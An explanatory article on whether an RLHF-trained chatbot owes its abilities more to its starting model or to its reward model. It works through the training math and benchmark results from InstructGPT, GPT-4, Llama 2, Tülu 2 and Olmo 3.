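# Does a Chatbot Trained with Human Feedback Owe Its Ability to Its Starting Model or to Its Reward Model?

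## How chatbots are trained from human feedback, and what the question asks

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to write answers that people prefer. Developers start from a model that can already predict text. They train a second model, the reward model, to imitate human judgements of answers, and then adjust the first model so that the reward model gives its answers high scores. Researchers applied the idea to simulated robots and Atari games in 2017 and to language models in 2019. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in 2022 made the method widely known.

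Both models contribute to what the finished chatbot can do, but people who build or study chatbots disagree about which contributes more. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because the terms "starting model", "capability" and "contributes more" each have several meanings.

### From text prediction to answers

Pretraining comes first. A neural network receives a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) at each position. Training adjusts the network's parameters, θ, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, write the quantity to be minimised, for a text of tokens x₁ to x_T, as

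$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log \pi_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The result is a base model. It has absorbed a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any pattern, but predicting web text is a different goal from helping a user. Chaudhari and colleagues call this gap "objective mismatch". The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert that appeared in print in 2026, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both name George W. Bush. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B then runs on into the governor of Florida, some dated news items and a note about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chatbot that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, gives the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

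Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual next step. Developers collect example answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token loss, normally counting only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). ChatGPT followed InstructGPT's recipe with small changes. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) had already pointed out that the loss used in SFT does not distinguish an important error, such as an invented fact, from a harmless one, such as a different choice of synonym.

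### Preference pairs and the reward model

Comparisons between answers provide some of the information that imitation lacks. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a person judges which are better. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36.

The judgements are noisy. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *How RLHF actually works*, Lambert describes the job as reading two coherent, multi-paragraph answers and choosing between them, normally on style and often without checking facts. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

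To build the reward model, developers usually take a copy of the SFT model and replace its last layer, which produces token probabilities, with one that produces a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. A statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, connects these numbers to human choices. It takes the probability that a person prefers answer y_w to answer y_l to be

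$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training then minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over the dataset D of comparisons, in which y_w is the answer the labeller chose and y_l the one the labeller rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

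The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows steadily as the rejected answer's score rises above the chosen one's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. A reward of 4.2 is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data 72% of the time, and the choices of other labellers 70% of the time. The labellers agreed with each other at roughly the same rate.

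A reward model is a language model with a new last layer, which complicates dividing credit between it and the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which brought the method to language models, started the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained network because a reward model needs to understand language. A better base model can therefore improve both the policy and the reward model.

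### Training the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy is the system that acts and receives rewards. Here it is the language model being trained, and its action is a complete answer. The policy gets a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This stage needs prompts (InstructGPT used 31,000) but no further human labels. The starting policy, meaning the policy when this stage begins, is usually the SFT model.

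Developers do not simply maximise the score. The standard RLHF objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy's distribution over answers has moved from the starting policy's. It equals the average of log[π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)] over the trained policy's own answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, and one that the starting policy would almost never have written contributes far more. The coefficient β sets how heavily the divergence is penalized. A larger β keeps the chatbot closer to its starting policy, even if that means less reward.

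Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing to a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the ones the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. The formula therefore includes both models, since the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score and is penalised for moving away from the starting policy.

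### PPO, DPO, best-of-n and verifiable rewards

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm used to train InstructGPT on this objective. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it for robotics and games. The policy produces new answers, and the algorithm estimates how much better or worse each was than expected and raises or lowers the probability of its tokens accordingly. It also tracks the ratio between a token's new probability and its old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that an untrained policy scored 0 and the best result 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it −0.39. The band restrains each update, but many small updates can still take the policy far from its starting point, so the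 KL penalty restrains the total distance.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and from that solution one can read off the reward that any given policy implies, up to a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt: β log[π(y|x)/π_start(y|x)]. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, put this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of r:

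$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answers relative to the rejected ones without sampling new answers. In tests on sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did as well as PPO-based training or better. A chatbot trained this way has no separate reward model, so the reward model's share of the credit can only mean the preference data's share.

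Best-of-n does not change the policy's parameters. The policy generates n answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Researchers commonly compute the resulting KL divergence from the original policy as log n − (n−1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for 16 answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used n as high as 60,000, which gives only about 10. The formula is not exact, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) contains an example in which the gap between it and the true divergence is unbounded. Best-of-n is still useful for dividing credit because the unchanged policy generates every answer, so any improvement comes from selection.

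Verifiable rewards replace the learned reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a program passes its tests. According to the RLHF Book, the name comes from the work on Tülu 3 in late 2024, which used only about 10,000 prompts for this stage, and DeepSeek R1 then made the approach famous. Style cannot sway such a check as it can a human labeller, but the check works only for tasks whose answers a machine can verify, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot to do.

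### Two meanings of "starting model"

"Starting model" can mean the base model, which has only been pretrained, or the starting policy, which has normally also gone through SFT. Writers don't always distinguish the two. For example, Rafailov and colleagues use "base reference policy" for a model that has already been through SFT.

The meaning of "starting model" determines whether the effects of SFT are attributed to it or to later training. If it means the starting policy, everything learned from the demonstrations is attributed to the starting model, and only later changes can be attributed to the reward model. If it means the base model, SFT is part of the later training, and comparing the finished chatbot with the base model does not separate the effects of SFT from those of the reward model.

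InstructGPT's results show how much the apparent effect of training depends on which model it is compared with. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to the GPT-3 base model in 85% of comparisons, and to the SFT model of the same size in 73%. Only the second figure isolates the effect of the reinforcement learning stage. In tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should use only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. But Interconnects points out that the reinforcement learning stage increased such inventions relative to the SFT model. The later training as a whole therefore roughly halved the problem, even though training against the reward model made it worse.

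SFT sometimes relies on reward models too. Ouyang and colleagues chose which version of their SFT model to keep by its reward-model score. Tülu 3's roughly one million SFT examples came largely from other chatbots, including GPT-4o, that had already been trained on human preferences. In such cases, some of the ability that seems to come from the starting policy actually comes from another developer's reward model.

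Developers occasionally skip SFT, and then the two meanings coincide. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* includes one such run on OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, which applied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards directly to the base model, with β set to zero. The reward rose over about a million attempts.

### Three measures of capability

Benchmark scores, the most familiar measure, record how often a model correctly answers questions of knowledge or reasoning. RLHF does not reliably raise them. InstructGPT's first versions did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP and a French-to-English translation task. The researchers had to mix pretraining text back into training to recover most of the loss.

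With the same models, human preference for the answers moved the other way. Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was better at following instructions, but this doesn't mean it knew more. Stiennon and colleagues found a similar reversal in summarisation. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Length can distort these preferences. At 6.7 billion parameters, differences in length accounted for about a third of the advantage that feedback training had over supervised training.

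What a model does by default also differs from what it can do given many attempts or a carefully written prompt. GPT-3 could answer questions about code, but it usually needed special prompting, while InstructGPT often did it when simply asked. For problems with checkable answers, researchers measure what a model can do over many attempts with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k tries. A model with a 5% chance of solving a certain problem on each try will usually fail on a single try, but it has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 independent tries. Training that raises the single-try chance from 5% to 90% would make the model much more useful, but would raise pass@64 only from 96% to nearly 100%. One of the main disputes is whether such training gives the model a new ability or makes an existing one dependable.

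### Level, gain and the comparison the question needs

Even with one measure and one meaning of "starting model", the question could be about either the level, which is the finished chatbot's score, or the gain, which is that score minus the starting policy's score.

Suppose a strong starting policy scores 70 and reaches 72 after RLHF, while a weak one goes from 40 to 50. The starting models explain why the first chatbot is better, since they were 30 points apart before RLHF and remained 22 apart after it. But RLHF achieved more with the weak model, which gained ten points rather than two. "What matters most" therefore has opposite answers depending on whether the question is about final scores or improvement. Gao and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they trained policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. They scored both with a larger reward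 model, a "gold" evaluator that stood in for human judgement. The larger policy scored higher throughout but improved less.

Neither quantity alone answers the question, because every training run combines one starting model with one reward model. Answering it requires changing one of the two, holding the other fixed, and comparing the results. To illustrate this, the invented example can include a second, poorer reward model, A, alongside the original, B.

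| Starting policy | Score at the start | After training with reward model A | After training with reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 45 | 50 |
| Strong | 70 | 71 | 72 |

Replacing the weak starting policy with the strong one raises the final score by 26 points under reward model A and 22 under B. Replacing A with B raises it by five points for the weak policy and one for the strong. The starting policy therefore affects the final score more in every comparison the table allows, although the better reward model doubles the gain from training for both policies. Because the effect of changing either part depends on the other part, neither has a fixed percentage of the credit.

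In a real experiment, it is also hard to say how large a change in the starting model equals a given change in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) varied the two sizes separately, using language-model judges as the reward models, and rated the resulting policies in head-to-head contests on the Elo scale used in chess. A policy of 8 billion parameters trained by a 4-billion judge rated 1645, averaged over its five best results. A 4-billion policy trained by a 14-billion judge rated 1630. Doubling the size of the policy thus produced about as good a chatbot as making the judge three and a half times as large. Whether that makes the policy more important depends on whether one counts parameters, the computation used in training, or the computation needed to run the chatbot afterwards, which the judge's size does not affect.

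Researchers take three positions on this question. The first is that a chatbot owes its ability mostly to its starting model, because pretraining supplies the knowledge and skill and later training mainly brings them out. The second is that the reward model matters more, because it determines which of the many answers a model could write it actually writes. The third is that the fit between the two matters most, because a reward model can improve the model being trained only if it separates the better from the worse among that model's own answers.

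## The case that the starting model does most of the work

OpenAI made this case in January 2022, when the InstructGPT models became the default on its service for developers. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says that one way to think of the training with human feedback is that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to bring out with prompts alone. OpenAI reasoned that the training had "a limited ability to teach the model new capabilities" because it used less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining.

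Although the later training used only 2% of the budget, it produced a chatbot that labellers strongly preferred to GPT-3. If GPT-3's abilities were merely locked, a good enough prompt should unlock them. OpenAI tried adding a prefix to GPT-3's prompts to put the model into an "instruction-following mode", and labellers still clearly preferred InstructGPT. This is compatible with OpenAI's claim that prompting alone draws these abilities out poorly. But it means that the abilities GPT-3 "already had" include some that users could not reliably use before the later training.

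### GPT-4's exam scores before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the March 2023 web page announcing the model, attributes its capabilities mainly to pretraining and adds that "RLHF does not improve exam performance (without active effort, it actually degrades it)". It credits later training with steering the model, since the base version needs a specially written prompt to get it to answer exam questions.

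OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores for both the base model and the finished model on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams.

| Exam (multiple-choice part) | GPT-4 base model | GPT-4 after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| LSAT (law school admission) | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
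| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| Average of all 28 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

On the multiple-choice exams, OpenAI began each prompt with sample questions in a similar format and correct explanations, and the model wrote its own explanation before choosing an answer. The samples showed the base model what to do, which is much of what RLHF would otherwise have to teach it. The exams therefore measured what each model could do with a carefully written prompt, not what it does by default. OpenAI did not compare the models on the free-response questions, because its way of sampling those answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

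Although the averages were nearly equal, thirteen scores rose and fifteen fell. Chance explains some of these changes. The GRE section had 40 questions, so a rise of ten percentage points is four more correct answers. The fall on the medical exam is harder to attribute to chance, because the exam had 1,080 questions and the finished model got about 35 fewer of them right. OpenAI's remark about "active effort" also suggests that the averages matched partly because its staff worked to prevent losses, as they had with InstructGPT. The finished GPT-4 was no better at these exams overall than its base model, but that doesn't mean RLHF had no effect on its abilities.

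On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10% of human test takers and GPT-4 around the top 10%. OpenAI changed more than the base model between the two, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, RLHF changed GPT-4's average exam score by only 0.3 points, so it is unlikely to be the source of the improvement.

Other measurements in the same report changed a great deal after further training. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can tell true statements from popular falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. The base model was also well calibrated, so answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were correct about 80% of the time, but later training made its calibration significantly worse.

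### Respecting the base model

Other arguments besides OpenAI's support the view that a chatbot's ability comes mostly from its starting model. A network learns an ability from data that display it, and pretraining offers far more such data than any set of demonstrations or comparisons. The reward model itself also depends on a pretrained network. LIMA, a chatbot made by supervised fine-tuning on about a thousand examples, became common evidence for this view because it seemed very capable despite so little fine-tuning data.

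People who hold this view argue that if later training mostly brings out existing abilities, its main danger is damaging them. They therefore advise developers to keep the changes small, use varied prompts so that the model's range does not narrow, and check that general abilities survive. OpenAI's experience with InstructGPT supports this advice. Training lowered the model's scores on academic tests, which OpenAI called an "alignment tax", and OpenAI found that mixing pretraining text back in reduced these losses more effectively than a heavier KL penalty did.

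In a 2023 essay on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that RLHF needs a very capable starting model and does not add basic abilities such as knowing how to code. He described it as a kind of style transfer combined with topic filtering and some gentle bug fixing. Yet he also called preference data "the most central part of creating models that people love". These claims are consistent only if how much people love a model is different from how capable it is.

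Making the starting model larger does not by itself remove that difference. Ouyang and colleagues observed that bigger language models are not inherently better at following a user's intent. So even someone who gives the starting model most of the credit has to specify which abilities they mean.

### The reweighting formula

A mathematical argument also supports this view. The standard RLHF objective rewards high scores and penalises distance from the starting policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that the best policy under this objective is the starting policy with its probabilities reweighted.

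For a single prompt x, the expected reward and the KL penalty are both averages over the trained policy's answers, so they combine into a single expression for the objective, J(π):

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not add up to 1 over all answers. Dividing it by its own total, Z(x), corrects this and defines a new policy:

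$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Substituting π* back into the objective gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. The best possible policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof line by line, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that it holds whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

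An answer whose starting probability is zero stays at zero, whatever its reward. For the rest, the odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp(difference in reward/β). Suppose β is 0.2 and a good answer scores one point more than every alternative. The factor is e⁵, or about 148. If the starting policy gives the good answer 1% of the time, the trained policy gives it

$$\frac{0.01\times148.4}{0.01\times148.4+0.99}\approx 0.60$$

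or 60% of the time. If the starting policy gives it once in a million tries, the same training raises it only to about 0.015%, or one try in 6,700. A user would see a transformed chatbot in the first case and no change in the second.

If all correct solutions to a problem earn the same reward, the formula applies to their combined probability rather than to the minute probability of any particular 300-word reply. A 1% starting probability then means that the starting policy solves the problem once in a hundred tries on average.

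Korbak and colleagues read the formula as a case of Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The starting policy is the prior belief about what a good answer looks like, the reward is the evidence, and the finished policy combines them. On this reading, the starting model is essential, but not necessarily more important than the reward. In the example, the starting policy supplied the good answer and the reward made it sixty times as common. The formula supports the case for the starting model by showing a limit of this kind of training, which makes existing answers more or less likely but does little for answers that were very rare.

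It also suggests why RLHF might harm calibration. Suppose a well-calibrated base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and the reward model scores A higher by 0.4. With β at 0.2, training would multiply the odds in favour of A by e², raising its probability to about 95% even though it is right only 70% of the time.

### Where the limit loosens

β strongly affects how tight the limit is. The table repeats the example for three values of β, again with the good answer scoring one point higher than all the others.

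| Starting probability of the good answer | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 60% | 99.6% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.05, even the answer that had a one-in-a-million chance under the starting policy gets most of the probability. The starting policy now contributes only a nonzero probability for that answer, and language models give nearly every text a nonzero probability.

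Repeated training has the same effect as a smaller β. Suppose developers train a policy, then use the result as the starting policy for another round with the same reward. The exponents add, so two rounds at β = 0.2 are equivalent to one round at 0.1, and four rounds to one at 0.05. Several major chatbots went through rounds like these. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes several for Meta's Llama 2 and six for Llama 3, with the best models of each Llama 3 round seeding the next. The formula fits Llama 3 only loosely, because its rounds used the reward model just to filter answers, followed by SFT and DPO. Even so, a penalty applied to each round separately does not keep the last model close to the first.

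Some developers have dropped the penalty altogether. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) removed it from the reinforcement learning stage of *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They called this common practice and found that it did not destabilise training. Korbak and colleagues showed that, in theory, the best policy without the penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely the starting model was to give it.

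In practice the starting policy still matters, because the algorithm can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. Olmo 3's version samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer in the group fails, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With eight answers per group, a solution that the policy finds 1% of the time appears in about 8% of groups, and one that it finds once in a million tries appears in about one group in 125,000. Early in training, rare answers are therefore nearly as hard to reach as they would be with the penalty.

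Another weakness of the formula is that it treats every prompt separately. A neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from one changes its answers to others. Rewarding careful working on easy problems might make a correct answer to a hard problem far more likely, even if the policy never produced that answer during training. Olmo 3 gives some evidence that learning carries over in this way. Its developers trained it to obey checkable constraints on its answers, then tested it on IFBench, whose constraints they had kept out of training. Reinforcement learning raised the score of the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version from 28.3 to 41.6. The 32-billion version rose from 34.4 to 47.6, and to 68.1 after a longer run.

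Finally, real training may not reach π*. A network of a given size may be unable to represent it, and developers normally stop before the policy has settled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. In such runs, much of the limit on how far the policy moves comes from the length of training rather than from β, so putting the nominal β into the formula could give a badly wrong forecast. The argument therefore explains well why short, cautious RLHF mostly brings out what a model can already do, but it applies much less to long runs with a weak penalty or none.

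### What each stage added to a Llama 2 chatbot

GPT-4's exam scores cover only the start and end of the process, so dividing the credit further requires scores from between the stages. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides them for a 13-billion-parameter model. The base model was Meta's Llama 2, and the SFT version was Tülu 2, a chatbot from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers then trained Tülu 2 with PPO against a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 machine-generated preference pairs.

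| Category | Llama 2 base | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 52.0 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Reasoning | 37.0 | 47.8 | 52.0 |
| Coding | 30.7 | 45.1 | 47.7 |
| Truthfulness | 32.7 | 56.6 | 71.5 |
| Safety | 32.7 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Instruction following | no score | 44.2 | 54.4 |

The evidence for the starting-model view is strongest on factuality, which is measured by MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects. Guessing earns 25 points, so the base model was 27 points above chance and the finished chatbot 31. Pretraining therefore supplied nearly nine-tenths of the chatbot's margin over chance. The choice of preference data made almost no difference. When Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 with DPO on 14 different datasets, factuality ended within about a point of where it began every time. They concluded that preference training "does not aid factuality" and is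 better suited to improving chat skills and style than to teaching new facts.

A similar pattern appears in a newer and smaller model. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) trained the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B on eight preference datasets. The model's MMLU score started at 40.6 and ended between 40.2 and 42.2, depending on the dataset. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the best dataset raised the score from 38.1 to 44.3. Both are multiple-choice tests that require some knowledge, so even the result for "knowledge" depends somewhat on which test is used.

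In reasoning and coding, the base model still accounts for most of the final score, but SFT added 10.8 points in reasoning and 14.4 in coding, and PPO added another 4.2 and 2.6. Ivison and colleagues found that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their working on mathematics problems when the prompt contained no examples of doing so. They suggested this might explain PPO's advantage in reasoning. If so, the extra points came from the policy making better use of skills it already had, which is consistent with the starting-model view.

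The results for truthfulness and safety are quite different. SFT raised the base model's truthfulness score by 24 points and PPO added another 15, more than doubling it. Safety rose by 59 points during SFT and not at all during PPO. These tests measure behaviour that web text does not consistently show, such as refusing a dangerous request while still answering a harmless one that resembles it. A model may have the knowledge to do this and still score badly until it is trained to. Preference training could also undo the behaviour. DPO on votes collected in 2024 by Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers, cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1 and left factuality almost unchanged.

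This table supports the starting-model view in every category if the starting model is the SFT version of Llama 2, which accounts for most of the final score in each category and all of it in safety. If the starting model is the Llama 2 base, the table supports the view for factuality, partly supports it for reasoning and coding, and contradicts it for truthfulness and safety.

### Newer models

The Llama 2 result reflects training in 2023 and early 2024. By 2026, as Lambert and the researcher Finbarr Timbers explained on Interconnects, developers had replaced almost every part of InstructGPT's recipe. They largely used synthetic examples instead of human demonstrations, and reward models were no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. For several leading open models, including DeepSeek V4, developers trained separate specialist models by reinforcement learning and then trained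 a single model to imitate them.

Olmo 3 was trained in the older three-stage sequence of SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and its developers published scores after each stage. In the last stage, the rewards came from automatic checks for mathematics, code and instruction following, and from a language model judge for general chat. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning first.

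| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.3 | 47.9 | 48.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench (unfamiliar constraints) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
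| AlpacaEval 2 (preference in chat) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Scores on knowledge tests again changed little. The MMLU score rose two points over the two later stages, and the PopQA score rose about one. In the 7-billion-parameter version, MMLU rose from 67.1 after SFT to 69.1, while PopQA fell from 16.5 to 14.1.

On AIME mathematics problems, however, the SFT model solved about one in twelve, and the finished model solved more than half. Supporters of the starting-model view can reply that the SFT model may have been able to solve many of those problems occasionally and that later training made it reliable, which single-try scores cannot rule out. But users get the single-try result, so for them most of this model's skill at competition mathematics came after SFT.

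There is some evidence that preference training improved more than reliability. In the reasoning version of Olmo 3, DPO also raised pass@k on the AIME problems, for values of k up to 32. Ettinger and colleagues took this to mean that preference training had extended the range of problems the model could solve. However, the preference pairs came from two Qwen models rather than from Olmo. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred answers, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Training an intermediate 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo to imitate the preferred answers lowered its average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers thus contributed something that neither the starting model nor further imitation had supplied.

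The same project tested how much the starting policy matters to reinforcement learning. Its researchers gave the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model the same kind of training from two starting points, one after SFT alone and the other after SFT and DPO. The resulting models averaged 71.9 and 74.1, respectively. These were single runs and the difference is modest, but the model that started after DPO never finished behind. It kept its lead on AlpacaEval, where reinforcement learning did not improve scores. The better start mattered less on OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems that the rewards targeted directly, and the two models finished about level there.

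Later training also takes more of the effort than it did in 2022. The first 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3 took about 47 days to pretrain and another nine for everything after, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Some of those nine days went on trial runs, and elapsed time only roughly reflects computation, but nine days out of 56 is 16%, well above the 2% that OpenAI based its argument on. In *Olmo 3*, a post about the release on Interconnects, Lambert wrote that the team had seen large gains at each stage and that "neither SFT nor RL is all you need" for models of this size.

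The base model's training has also changed. After its main pretraining, Olmo 3's base model was midtrained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, which deliberately included instructions with answers and examples of step-by-step reasoning. This material would once have been part of SFT, and using it earlier means that its effects are credited to the base model. Those effects can be large. *How2Everything* (2026) scored OLMo 2 models at successive points in training on how well they wrote how-to instructions. Midtraining raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 10.4 to 22.3 and the 1-billion-parameter model's from 1.6 to 6.4.

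## The case that the reward model drives capability, and where its own strength comes from

People who give the reward model most of the credit argue that a model trained on example answers learns to write like the people who wrote them, so nothing pushes it to write better than the best of them. A reward model only has to recognise a better answer, not write one. If the model being trained occasionally writes an answer better than its examples, training against the reward model can make such answers common, and the chatbot may end up writing better than the people who wrote the examples.

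### What Meta concluded from Llama 2

Meta's researchers made this argument in *Llama 2* (2023), which describes how they built the chatbot version of that model. Many of them had preferred supervised training at first. After collecting 27,540 demonstrations, they compared human-written answers with the fine-tuned model's answers on 180 examples and found that the model's were often about as good. So they stopped collecting demonstrations and focused on collecting human comparisons between model answers, eventually gathering more than 1.4 million.

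The researchers reasoned that annotators differ widely in how well they write. SFT teaches the model to reproduce that whole range, including the careless answers, so it can write no better than the most skilled annotators. Annotators agree more when they compare answers than when they write them, and they can judge answers that they could not have written. The reward model quickly learns to give the worst answers low scores, and training then removes them. The researchers concluded that the writing ability of language models, which exceeds that of human annotators on some tasks, is "fundamentally driven by RLHF".

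They proposed this as a hypothesis but did not test it, for example by spending the same money on more and better demonstrations. Their check of 180 examples can also support the starting-model view, because fewer than 28,000 demonstrations had produced a model that often wrote as well as the people who wrote those demonstrations. Most of that skill must have come from pretraining.

In *Llama 2*, Meta's researchers also called the accuracy of the reward model one of the most important proxies for the quality of the final chatbot. They wrote that, other things being equal, a better reward model translates directly into a better chatbot. As they collected more comparisons each week, their reward models became more accurate and successive versions of the chatbot improved. Larger reward models also did better than smaller ones. But each new version of the chatbot also had more prompts and started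 from new samples, and the last one added PPO to the earlier method, so these results do not isolate the effect of accuracy. Later studies have found a much looser link between accuracy and results.

Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with annotators on only 63% of its test comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. It agreed with them 81% of the time when they called one answer "significantly better" and 55% of the time when they saw little or no difference. Meta's researchers argued that the clear cases matter most for improving the chatbot. A reward model that is unreliable on near-ties can still steer a chatbot away from its bad answers.

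The chatbot's measured gain depends on the judge. According to Meta's own reward models, it overtook ChatGPT after three rounds of training, but it had been trained to score well on those models. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest version won more than 60% of comparisons. But human raters preferred the largest version to ChatGPT in only 36% of comparisons, called 31.5% ties, and preferred ChatGPT in the rest. Their prompts included no coding or reasoning, so the result measures helpfulness in conversation.

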